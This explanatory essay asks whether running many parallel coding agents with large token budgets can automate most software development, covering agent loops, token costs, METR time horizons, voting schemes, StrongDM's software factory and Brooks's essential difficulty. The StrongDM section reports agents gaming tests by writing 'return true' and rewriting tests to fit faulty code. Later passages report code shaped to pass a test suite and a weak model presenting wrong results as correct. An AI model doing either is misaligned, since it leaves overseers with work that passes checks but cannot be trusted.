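# Can AI coding agents automate most software development by scaling up parallel agents and token budgets?

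## Coding agents, token budgets and what would count as automation

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools that let it read and change a software project's files, run the program and respond to the result. Earlier AI programming tools mostly completed lines or answered questions, and a person had to add each suggestion to the code. By 2026, several companies were selling agents that could work unattended for hours or days, and some engineers were running dozens or hundreds of them on a single project.

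Some engineers and forecasters think today's models already program well enough to automate most software development. In their view, the remaining engineering problem is to run many instances of a model at once, give them roles, have them check each other's work and pay for all the text they read and write. Others think the limit is the models' judgement, the shortage of reliable tests, or the parts of the job that happen away from the code. The two camps often mean different things by "most software development", which explains some but not all of their disagreement.

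### The loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness (or scaffold), gives it tools, instructions and a place to work. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the folder the agent is working in, and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

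Anthropic's *Agent loop*, part of the documentation for the company's agent Claude Code, describes a small job in which the agent fixes failing tests in a site's login code. On the first turn, the model requests a test run, and three tests fail. On the second, it reads the login code and the test file. On the third, it edits the code and runs the tests again, and all three pass. On the fourth, it reports the fix in one sentence, and the loop ends.

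The tests in that example are the verifier, meaning whatever determines whether work is correct. A verifier can also be a compiler, a reference program whose output the new program must match, another model, or a person. Here the tests were fast and cost almost nothing to run, so the agent could see when it had failed and try again without asking anyone.

The prompt grows with every step, and every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once. As a long job nears that limit, the harness compacts the conversation, replacing the older history with a summary. An agent on its second day of work therefore relies largely on notes about what came before. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early on. Anthropic advises putting lasting rules in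 a separate file, which the harness includes in every request.

### Tokens and what they cost

Models read and write in tokens, and their developers charge by the token. One token is roughly three-quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The charge for output also covers the reasoning a model does before its visible answer, so a two-line reply can be expensive.

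A token budget is a limit on how many tokens a task may use, or on how much money it may spend on them. In Anthropic's harness, the user can cap the number of turns or the dollars spent. Without a cap, the loop runs until the model stops calling tools, which can take a long time on a request like "improve this codebase".

An agent's bill grows faster than the number of steps it takes, because the harness sends the whole history back to the model at each step. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens. The last prompt is 100,000 tokens long, but the model processes about 2.55 million input tokens over the whole job. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's most capable generally available model for technical work in late 2026, lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At that rate, the input alone costs about $20.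 With caching, the provider stores the computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt and charges $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it, which reduces the input cost to under $2. But this saving is easily lost. Bolin describes a bug in which Codex listed its tools in an inconsistent order, so the beginning of the prompt no longer matched and the cache was useless.

### Time horizons

We need a measure of task difficulty to say how much agents can do with a given token budget. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and then ran AI agents on the same tasks. The set included a nine-minute task to find a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation and an eight-hour task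 to make a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster.

For each agent they fitted a curve:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when its input is zero. The values of h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than those at 50%.

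The number measures how long a task takes a person who is new to the project, not how long an agent can run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A "two-hour task" may therefore take only ten minutes for the developer whose job is at stake.

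The measurements had also become very uncertain by 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, but the 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. There were too few very long tasks to tell strong models apart. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

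The gap between test tasks and ordinary work may be larger still. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

### Three ways to spend more

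Someone with a larger budget can run one agent for longer by raising the cap on turns or the setting for how much the model reasons at each step. This suits work in which every step depends on the last. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Because the steps must be done in order, the work takes time, and a long enough run goes through compaction more than once.

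The money can also buy repeated attempts at the same task. Ten agents might work on it without seeing each other's work, and the user keeps the best result but pays for all ten. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds would be 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is 97% for five tries at a 50% task. Repetition helps less on real tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Repetition helps with the inconsistent third, so on those figures it would raise the success rate to about two-thirds, and further attempts would add little. (METR's standard is six runs per task, so a few of the tasks that GPT-5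 always failed might be solved in a hundred tries.) Repetition also needs a verifier to pick out the attempt that worked.

The case for scaling relies most heavily on splitting a job among agents. Osmani (2026), in *The future of agentic coding*, imagines a new feature that needs server code, changes to the user interface, and tests. Three agents each take one part and work at the same time, and the engineer reviews and combines their proposed changes. The agent that wrote the tests may have to revise them if the other two changed something along the way. Several agents working this way on one project are called an agent team, or swarm. In larger teams, some agents act as planners, which split the goal into tasks, and others as workers, which carry out the tasks.

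Splitting a job among agents saves time and makes the limited context window less of a problem. A subagent, an instance that another agent starts for part of a job, has its own context window. Its reading and tool calls stay in that window, and only a summary goes back to the agent that started it. But every new instance has to learn the project from scratch, and a summary leaves things out.

METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. A team of agents can obviously divide up such work. It is much less obvious that a team can complete a single connected task that would take one person a thousand hours, which is why the large projects that Cursor and Anthropic gave to teams of agents have drawn so much attention.

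### From imitation companies to agent teams

Giving model instances different jobs goes back at least to the summer of 2023, when two research systems imitated a software company. In ChatDev, instances of a model played a chief executive, a chief technology officer, a programmer, a reviewer and a tester, and talked in pairs through design, coding, testing and documentation. Its developers reported that it could produce a small program in under seven minutes for less than a dollar. MetaGPT cast its instances as product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester, but it relied less on conversation and required each role to hand the next one a document in a set format, such as a list of requirements or a design. Both systems produced programs on the scale of a simple game. Their models could take in only a few thousand to a few tens of thousands of tokens at once.

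The main change by 2026 was that a single agent could find its way around a large project, run the tests and correct its own mistakes. The 2023 systems had needed separate characters for some of these tasks. Company titles largely gave way to roles based on the work, such as planning, carrying out and reviewing. Osmani describes products from GitHub, Google, OpenAI and Cursor in which an agent works on its own copy of the code and returns a pull request, a proposed change that a person can inspect before merging it. A model can also coordinate other agents, as Fable 5.2 did in Anthropic's own testing with hundreds of subagents, and at times more than a thousand.

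In late 2026 the leading models could work for days on loosely defined engineering problems. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades a change on whether a project's maintainer would merge it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 32.4%, and the best entries from OpenAI and Google in Anthropic's comparison scored 42.8% and 41.1%. Models did less well on work without an automatic check. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

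### What "most software development" could mean

Automation of software development can be measured by code, tasks or jobs. The share of code lines written by a model is simple to count, but it can approach 100% even when a person directs every change. A second measure is how many tasks an agent takes from request to finished result without a person stepping in. Benchmarks and time horizons come closest to measuring this. The third is whether AI can do the job, meaning most of what employers pay developers for. METR warns that success on tasks does not establish this. Even an eight-hour time horizon, it says, would not mean that AI can do a professional's day of work, because professionals know their projects, deal with other people and often have goals that no program can score.

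Suppose the owner of an online furniture shop wants to let customers pay in instalments through an outside lender. The figures here are invented, but the case is ordinary. The shop's developer has a 40-hour week to add the option and, before coding agents, would have spent 12 of those hours writing and testing code.

An agent now writes the button on the checkout page, the server code that connects to the lender, and the tests. The developer rewrites 30 of the 1,500 lines, so the agent's share of the code is 98%.

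The developer has ten coding tasks for the week. The agent finishes six of them alone, which is barely most of them. It is helped by the lender's practice system, where a simulated payment either goes through or fails. It gets stuck on the other four or gets them wrong. One needs a password that the lender issues only after someone signs a contract. Another concerns refunds. When a customer returns two of six chairs, nobody has written down whether the next instalment should shrink or the last one should be cancelled, so the specification, the description of what the program must do, is incomplete.

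The developer spends the other 28 hours comparing lenders' fees, asking the warehouse how it actually handles partial returns, settling with the accountant how to book money that arrives three days late, watching the first live payments, and dealing with a customer who paid twice. Agents can help with some of this, and a believer in scaling would add that a better agent could write to the warehouse itself. But an agent that takes over only the coding replaces at most 12 of the 40 hours the shop pays its developer for.

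The answer depends on the job. If the developer had spent the week moving the site to a new version of its database software, with thorough tests already in place, they would have had little to decide and few people to ask. An agent might then have done most of the work by any of the three measures.

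## The case that more agents and more tokens are enough

In the furniture shop, one agent did the coding and one developer did everything else. People who think scaling is enough would ask how much of the developer's work fifty agents could have done with a simulated lender, simulated customers returning chairs, and a token budget closer to the developer's salary.

Their argument has several authors, and none of them sets out every step. Pieced together from their writing, it has four premises and a conclusion:

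1. Models already do small pieces of programming well. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, dates the change to an October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Before that, he writes, errors piled up over a long job until the program collapsed.
2. Large jobs split into small pieces. Osmani (2026), in *The Factory Model*, considers engineers who run as many as fifty agents in parallel, each with its own task.
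3. Tests and other model instances catch the errors. According to StrongDM's *The Principles*, feeding results back to the agents lets a system "self-correct and compound correctness".
4. Tokens cost less than wages, or are worth paying for in the same way. Matan Grinberg, who runs the coding-agent company Factory, expects technology chiefs to justify each extra token as they now justify each extra hire, according to Sequoia Capital's *Factory’s Matan Grinberg*.
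5. What remains is therefore the harness and the bill. StrongDM's advice on obstacles comes under the heading "Apply More Tokens", and it is to look for a form in which the model can understand the problem.

Osmani only partly agrees. He thinks agents have largely solved writing code but not checking it, and that people still have to review the results. *When to Use Subagents* (2026) concludes that splitting a task among agents offers little advantage over using a single agent when the parts depend closely on each other, and that adding more agents does not reliably help.

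### Retries, chains and votes

The simplest way to use more tokens is to try each task again. Real tasks gain less from this than the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, would suggest, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds and k is the number of attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), a model attempted SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from open-source projects. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If every issue had been equally hard, five attempts each would have fixed 58%. The gain was still large, but most of the extra attempts went to issues that the model rarely or never solved.

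The 56% counts an issue as fixed if any of the 250 attempts passes the benchmark's own tests. Without those tests, someone would still have to find a good fix among the 250 candidates. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026), which generated eight fixes for each of 500 tasks, cautions that a best-of-eight score shows only whether any candidate passes and can't be used to choose among them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) assumes that verifiers make mistakes, and measures those mistakes to determine how much to rely on the verifier.

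A long job is more like a chain in which every step has to be right. If each of n steps has probability p of success, the whole chain succeeds with probability p^n. At 99% per step, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 tries. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) uses this formula as a baseline for a five-step tax task and states that it assumes that steps succeed or fail independently and that no retry repairs a failed step.

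Agent teams can repair faulty steps, for example by voting. Suppose five instances do each step and the harness keeps the majority answer. If their errors are independent, three or more of the five will be wrong only about once in 100,000 steps, and a chain of 1,000 steps will succeed about 99% of the time. This takes 5,000 model calls instead of 1,000, a modest increase for an improvement of that size.

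But this depends heavily on the instances making their errors independently. If each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being one that every instance gets wrong, no amount of voting will lift the success rate of a thousand-step chain above 37%. Voting also lowers accuracy on a choice between two answers when the model is wrong more often than right. A model that is right 40% of the time is right only 32% of the time under a majority vote of five instances, even if their errors are independent.

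Good tests add more reliability per call than voting does. If a perfect test followed every step, and the agent could try each step up to three times, the chain would succeed 99.9% of the time and need only about 1,010 calls on average. So the case for scaling is strongest where developers already have good tests or can get agents to build them.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried voting on a chain about a thousand times as long. Their task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves (2^20 − 1). Leading models working alone could usually manage five or six disks, and beyond that their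 success rate fell to zero. Cognizant (2025), the technology services company whose AI lab led the work, puts the limit for single models at hundreds of steps.

Meyerson and colleagues used a new model instance for each move. Its prompt contained a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The instance returned the next move and the resulting position, which the harness passed to the next instance. They chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a separate reasoning stage, after measuring error rates and prices for several models on a sample of moves. The reasoning model o3-mini made fewer errors, but the full run would have cost far more with it.

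For each move, the harness collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case, the right answer wins with probability

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

where p is the chance that a single answer is right and k is the required lead. Take an error rate of one in a thousand, which is roughly what the experiment found for short replies. A lead of two votes would then complete the puzzle about 35% of the time, and a lead of three about 99.9% of the time. The third vote adds only about half to the bill. The required lead also grows very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

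The harness discarded any reply that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the requested format. Long replies were a sign that the model's reasoning had gone wrong, and the error rate rose to around one in ten for replies over about 700 tokens.

The run finished without a mistake, though one move needed 18 rounds of voting. It also gave some early evidence on whether the model's errors are independent. In a trial on 10,000 sampled moves, two separate runs never got the same move wrong. In the full puzzle, if errors were independent, the first two answers should both have been wrong on at most one or two moves. This happened much more often when long and badly formatted replies were kept, and discarding them removed some of the overlap. A few moves were unusually hard for the model, although all the moves are much alike, and Meyerson and colleagues could not identify why.

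The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The prompt included the strategy, so each instance only had to carry it out. Meyerson and colleagues had defined the steps in advance, and a short description of the disks gave each instance all the context it needed about the work so far. They also knew the right answer to every move, so they could measure the error rate before choosing how many votes to use. Each answer was one move and one position, so the harness could count votes by looking for exact matches.

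Very little of this carries over to programming. Two agents that write the same 200-line feature will almost never produce the same text, even if both versions work, so something has to judge whether they are equivalent. Meyerson and colleagues suggest using a model to do this, so the vote is only as reliable as that model's judgment. The method also depends heavily on small steps. Under their cost formula, at 99% accuracy per move, giving each instance 1,000 moves instead of one would multiply the cost more than ten-thousandfold, because long answers rarely match.

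The paper acknowledges most of these limits. It separates execution (following a plan) from insight (coming up with one) and says that its experiment tests only execution. It also asks whether some important problems can't be split finely enough. In a preliminary extension, agents voted on how to divide a problem as well as on the answers, and this approach showed some promise at multiplying large numbers.

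*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) applies the mathematics of error-correcting codes to agent teams. It finds that the million-step design fits its theory, in which small steps and redundancy can keep errors near zero. The paper excludes ordinary debate between agents, where messages can be both persuasive and wrong.

Meyerson and colleagues nevertheless end with a much larger claim, that today's models have "just about all the raw intelligence needed" for organisation-scale systems. It is impressive that a cheap model can follow a known plan for a million steps, but the puzzle is weak evidence for the larger claim because somebody has to supply the plan.

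### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM, which makes software for controlling who can access a company's systems, has tried to develop real products this way. McCarthy, its co-founder and chief technology officer, started an AI team in July 2025 with two engineers, Jay Taylor and Navan Chauhan. From the first day, they wrote no code by hand. McCarthy now says that people must not write or review code, and he calls the arrangement a software factory.

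People still decide what to build. In StrongDM's summary, they define what the system should do, which situations it must handle and what constraints apply. The agents then write code, run it and revise it until it works. StrongDM's *Techniques* advises separating interactive work from fully specified work, so that a person is involved while the intention is still unclear and the agents run alone once that intention is fully spelled out.

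McCarthy writes that the team made little progress until it added tests, and that the agents then began to take shortcuts. One was to write "return true". A function that should check whether a user may open a file, but always returns true, will pass any test that tries only permitted users. Agents could also rewrite a test to match faulty code if the test was stored alongside the code.

So the team started writing scenarios. Each scenario describes something a user does from beginning to end, and the team often keeps it outside the codebase as a held-out test. A language model judges the results. StrongDM's software often contains AI agents, so its behaviour varies from run to run. Instead of a simple pass or fail, McCarthy's team therefore estimates the fraction of runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user, which it calls satisfaction. The agents keep working until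 the held-out scenarios pass and go on passing.

The team needed somewhere to run the scenarios. StrongDM's product manages permissions across other companies' services, which limit how often a program may call them and may treat heavy testing as abuse. The team therefore had agents build working imitations of six services: Okta (which manages employee logins), Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) gives a rough account of the method, in which the team gave its agents a service's public documentation and had them write a small program that answered requests as the real service would. Taylor added that the team aimed for complete compatibility with the popular code libraries that programmers use to connect to each service. StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe* says that the team then compared each imitation with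 the live service until it stopped finding differences.

With the clones, StrongDM can run thousands of scenarios an hour and test failures that would be dangerous on a live system. Willison, a programmer who writes widely about AI tools, visited in October 2025, when the team was three months old. He saw simulated test users that run through scenarios on the clones around the clock. A screenshot from the Slack clone shows a series of newly created simulated employees, each of whom will soon need access to something, introducing themselves.

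The clones are the most interesting part of StrongDM's case because they let a team use tokens to fix a shortage of tests. McCarthy says engineers had always been able to copy a service like this but never proposed it because they knew their managers would refuse to pay. If agents make code cheap, they also make elaborate tests cheap. The furniture shop's developer, who relied on the lender's practice system, could have had agents build a clone of the lender's service. But the clone would not have shown what the shop wanted to happen when a customer returned two of six chairs.

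McCarthy compares the periods before and after late 2024 with a chart of two lines. Conffab's *StrongDM Software Factory* (2026) reproduces the chart, in which one line is multiplied by 1.01 at each step and the other by 0.99. The lower line is the chain formula from above. The upper line cannot be a probability, since it passes 1 immediately, and is better read as software that improves a little each time the agents work on it. McCarthy gives no data behind the chart and does not report how many defects reached customers or how much the team shipped.

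Outsiders could at least inspect what StrongDM released. One release, a coding agent called Attractor, consisted of three documents describing the program for other people's agents to build, with no code. A commenter on the discussion site Hacker News used Claude to build a working agent from them and was struck by their detail, which ran to 6,000 or 7,000 lines. The other release, a database for agents' conversation histories, had about 32,000 lines of code. Another commenter spent a few minutes with it and found errors that the program silently ignored, a single block of 800 lines, and code that chose what to do next by searching its own error messages for certain words.

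The problems the commenter raised were mostly flaws in how the code was built, and the commenter was not sure that any of them was a bug. A member of the team promised to have agents work on them, adding that the code had not yet been fully optimised and that human experts could still generally beat the models. Some participants argued that such flaws do not matter if the program meets its requirements, and that anyone who needs it to be fast can test for speed. Others replied that code contains far more decisions than any specification or test suite will record.

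Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects instead to having the same kind of model write the code and judge whether it works, because the writer and the judge may miss the same fault. It also asks who would be liable if StrongDM's security software failed because of a line that no person had read.

### What the factory costs

McCarthy's best-known rule is that a team's factory has "room for improvement" if the team has not spent at least $1,000 per engineer on tokens that day. This is advice, and he does not say how much StrongDM actually spends. At Fable 5.2's late-2026 price for output, $1,000 buys 25 million tokens, or nearly 19 million words.

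Willison admired the clones and the hidden scenarios, but wrote that the method was far less interesting to him at $20,000 a month per engineer. The question then was whether a company's products were profitable enough to cover that cost. He added that building a lasting software business also looks very different when a competitor with coding agents might copy a new feature in a few hours. His own $200-a-month subscription gave him plenty of room to experiment, although he was not running simulated testers around the clock.

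One Hacker News commenter defended the figure by saying it came to $240,000 a year, about a new graduate's total pay at the largest technology companies, and thought Claude did better work than most of the junior engineers they had known. Another said that people were taking the number too literally, and that McCarthy's point was that a team with spare tokens should spend them on systems that check and improve what it has already made.

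The comparison with salaries is less favourable than it looks, because StrongDM still pays its engineers as well as buying tokens. If an engineer costs a company $240,000 a year and uses the same amount in tokens, that engineer has to do the work of two engineers without tokens for the company to break even.

One critic in the thread suspected that the announcement was meant to attract a buyer. A team member replied that StrongDM had agreed to a sale the month before. Delinea (2026), another security company, completed the purchase on 5 March.

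By the spring, Willison had softened his view of the first rule, the ban on typing code. In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast* (Willison, 2026), he says such a ban had seemed crazy to him six months earlier, and that he now types only about 5% of his own code.

The best later evidence on cost comes from a startup that reached McCarthy's figure by accident. Pike (2026), in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*, describes how he and his co-founder automated more and more of their coding until she was shipping 30 changes in a day. Then he added up the bills and found they were spending $10,000 a week, or $1,000 each per day over a five-day week. He pointed out that the same money would hire a pretty good engineer. They cut the spending heavily within a couple of days and kept most of their speed.

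Much of what they had been paying for was waste. Their agents had been reading the full output of test runs when the single word "success" would have been enough. Agents running on rented servers submitted unfinished work about ten times as often as sessions led by a person, and every submission triggered another round of automated tests and model-based checks. Pike also recommends cheaper models for easy jobs, but warns that a weak model may spend a long time on a hard job and present a wrong result as correct. Their spending was therefore a poor measure of how much useful work the agents were doing. He adds that people at AI companies can easily miss this because they do not pay for their own tokens.

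Other companies differed widely in how much they considered reasonable to spend. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, quotes an engineer at a financial technology company where some developers spent $500 a day on Claude Code. It also quotes a developer at a games studio of similar size that considered $200 a month too much.

Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026) reports that a team of two went from merging 31 changes in April to 931 in November. Changes vary in size, so the team did not necessarily produce thirty times as much software. Urgent repairs to the live product never exceeded eight in a month, and only one of the four in November was for a defect. The team consistently spent more on running automated tests than on AI.

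## The cases that scale will not be enough

At StrongDM, people still decide what to build. Critics of the scaling case think such work is the real difficulty in software development, though they disagree about why more agents would not take it over. Some think today's models lack the judgement for it, and that running a thousand copies of a model would not add any. Others think most of a software project happens away from the code, so even flawless coding agents would shorten it only a little. A model with better judgement would plan the furniture shop's instalment feature better, but the shop would still have to wait just as long for the lender to sign the contract.

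### A thousand copies of one judgement

Several parts of programming can't be checked quickly. Whoever splits a job into tasks has to foresee where the tasks will conflict. A design can seem fine for a year, until somebody asks for a feature that is almost impossible to add to it. Sometimes the important step is to doubt a result even though it has passed every test.

Suppose the shop's database has room for one payment per order. An agent adding instalments could redesign the payment records, or it could store the schedule as text in the order's notes field. Both versions pass the checkout tests. But if the agent uses the notes field, the code for refunds, accounts and reminder emails will have to extract the schedule from free text, and running fifty more agents would only add code that depends on this mistake faster.

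Extra instances help if one of them proposes a good design and something can recognise it. If a model proposes a sound design one time in 20, fifty attempts have a 92% chance of including at least one. But no test can identify it, and a model that prefers something else 19 times in 20 is a poor judge of which design to keep.

The record of harnesses up to 2025 supported this objection. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gave his impression that harnesses had brought "extremely minimal gains" to general software engineering. He guessed that OpenAI's o3 had improved on its predecessor o1 mostly through more reinforcement learning. In this training, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and behaviour that scores well becomes more likely.

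Training can substantially raise a model's success rate without any extra agents. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports raising an open model from 11% to 39% on SWE-bench Verified, a close relative of SWE-bench Lite, with one attempt per issue. Brown and colleagues raised the success rate by a similar factor by making 250 attempts per issue. The models and issues differed, so these figures don't show which method is better. But a developer pays for training only once, while repeated attempts add to the cost of every task.

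### Mechanize's alternative

The startup Mechanize has built a business on the view that training will automate software engineering. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) point out that AI companies can already run tens of millions of copies of a model in parallel, and that this is "still not enough". They argue that nobody could have trained GPT-4 on all the text that existed in 1980, even with enough computing power, and that software engineering in 2025 similarly lacked the data it needed.

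Their remedy has two stages. A model first learns from recordings or examples of professionals at work, so that it succeeds often enough to earn some reward in the second stage. It then practises by reinforcement learning in simulated workplaces, called environments. Erdil and colleagues considered the environments of 2025 crude, and compared training in them to learning a job without internet access or standard industry tools, and with no more than two colleagues.

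Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, estimate how much practice this would take. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, trained on about 600,000 maths problems. At five minutes each, a person would need about six years of continuous work to do them. Using a thousand times as much computation, roughly what leading developers used for the earlier stage of training on text, would require about 6,000 years of tasks. Barnett and colleagues round this to 10,000 years and say that only the order of magnitude is likely to be right.

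Barnett and colleagues propose to find those tasks by having models copy existing software. Each exercise pairs a detailed specification with a working program, so the copy can be checked by whether it behaves like the original. To rebuild a 10,000-line encryption tool, a model has to follow instructions exactly, notice its own earlier mistakes and keep going through what would take a person a month. They doubt this would be enough for full automation, because a model could excel at coding but still be bad at management or at planning outside software.

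Mechanize sells training environments to the leading AI labs, so it profits if they accept the argument. Erdil and colleagues also acknowledge a gap in it. A program can easily check whether a change passes thorough tests, but it is much harder to grade whether code will be easy to maintain or whether an agent avoided an irreversible decision. If this kind of judgement can't be scored automatically, it is hard to train and hard to find through repeated attempts. Mechanize's plan and StrongDM's factory are therefore both short of reliable verifiers.

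*The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) gives a more recent view of what models lack. It reviews the code and history of a C compiler that a team of Claude instances wrote at Anthropic. A compiler translates a program from the language people write into instructions a machine can run. Lattner, who created LLVM, a widely used set of components for building compilers, called the result a milestone and compared it to the early work of a strong undergraduate team. But several design choices seemed aimed at passing the tests, and he expected the compiler to do badly on programs outside its test suite. He also found nothing new in it. He argues that a test suite can guide agents towards a known goal, but that no such suite exists for ideas nobody has had yet.

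### Why a harness may matter more now

Greenblatt's judgement was about the models of early 2025, but he wrote that harnesses might eventually matter once AI systems were constantly building new ones for themselves and each other.

The chain formula suggests that harnesses become more useful as models improve. If a model gets 90% of steps right, it will complete a harness's 20-step plan about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete the same plan about 82% of the time. So the failure of an experiment with agent teams in 2024 is weak evidence that the same experiment would fail today with a stronger model.

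By late 2026, large teams of agents were producing software that people used. Willison describes an official emulator from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that lets developers test programs against local copies of AWS services. A huge swarm of agents wrote it, making 29,684 commits (saved changes) in the first three weeks. This is strong evidence that a harness can keep many agents busy on one product. It is weaker evidence about the agents' judgement, because the emulator imitates services AWS already had, and the number of commits does not show how many were worth making.

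Defenders of scale also reply that only a small part of the work needs judgement. Suppose a project takes 100 million output tokens, 5 million of them for planning. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million, using that model throughout would cost $4,000. If it did only the planning and a model at a tenth of the price did the rest, the cost would be $580. The 5% is an assumption, but the compiler's history suggests that planning can be a small share of the work. Lattner found that the first major commit set out the basic architecture almost in one go.

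But that was a textbook architecture. Lattner thinks Claude had learned it from LLVM and GCC, the two best-known open-source compilers, and had in effect translated large parts of them into another programming language. A new kind of product might need far more planning, and the plan might have to change once the work began. The cheap workers would then have to notice problems with the plan, which requires judgement they were supposed not to need. Part of the objection also holds even if the reply is right, because if the best model's plan decides the outcome, adding workers will not improve that plan.

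### Brooks on essential difficulty

The argument that factors outside the code limit software development is much older than language models. *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986) predicted that no single advance would make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. It divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones.

The essential difficulties of software lie in working out its data, its rules and how its parts depend on each other, whatever language the programmer uses. Accidental difficulties come from expressing all this for a machine, and better tools can remove them. High-level languages, for instance, spared programmers from thinking about individual machine instructions, and Brooks reports that most observers credited them with at least a fivefold productivity gain. He thought the largest accidental difficulties were already gone. Removing the rest could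 not bring a tenfold gain unless they still took up at least nine-tenths of all effort.

Brooks gave four reasons why the essential part stays hard. Software has few repeated parts, so a larger program is also more complicated. It has to conform to arbitrary rules that other people made, as the furniture shop's code must fit the lender's system and the accountant's books. It keeps changing, because people who like a program find new uses for it. Nobody can draw it on one sheet of paper the way an architect draws a floor plan.

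Fred Brooks argued in "No Silver Bullet" that the hardest single part of building software is deciding exactly what to build. Clients usually do not know, he wrote, and cannot fully specify a modern product until they have tried some versions of it. A shop owner, for example, might not discover that the shop's software lacks a refund rule until the first customer sends back two chairs.

Brooks was unimpressed by artificial intelligence. "The hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it," he wrote. He found it hard to imagine how programs could write other programs from a description of the problem, except in a few well-defined fields such as sorting. Agents now do this routinely for ordinary software, so that part of his argument no longer holds.

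Brooks's distinction has held up better, but people sometimes read too much into it. It shows that a tool which only helps with expression cannot bring huge gains, but leaves open whether a machine can do the essential work. An agent that chooses the database structure, or asks the owner about returned chairs before writing any code, is working on what he called the essence. One of his own remedies was to build rough prototypes so that clients could find out what they wanted, and an agent can build several in an afternoon.

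### When the specification becomes the program

Some programmers go further and argue that a complete specification is itself a program. A program determines what happens in every case, so a document that did the same would contain the same decisions and take as much care to write.

Haskell for all's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), by the programmer Gabriella Gonzalez, tests the idea on Symphony, an OpenAI program for coordinating agents. OpenAI published a specification and invited people to have their own agents build Symphony from it. Gonzalez found that much of the specification was effectively code. It listed database fields, gave the exact formula for the delay before a retry, and in places used pseudocode. When Claude Code tried to build Symphony in the language Haskell, the result had several bugs. After Gonzalez prompted Claude Code to fix them, the program still made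 no progress on a request to create an empty code repository.

One failed build is weak evidence, and StrongDM's published specification did yield a working agent. Symphony's specification was about one-sixth the length of OpenAI's own implementation. Gonzalez takes this as a sign that the specification was already long, but it also means that someone who could rely on an agent would write about one-sixth as much as a programmer.

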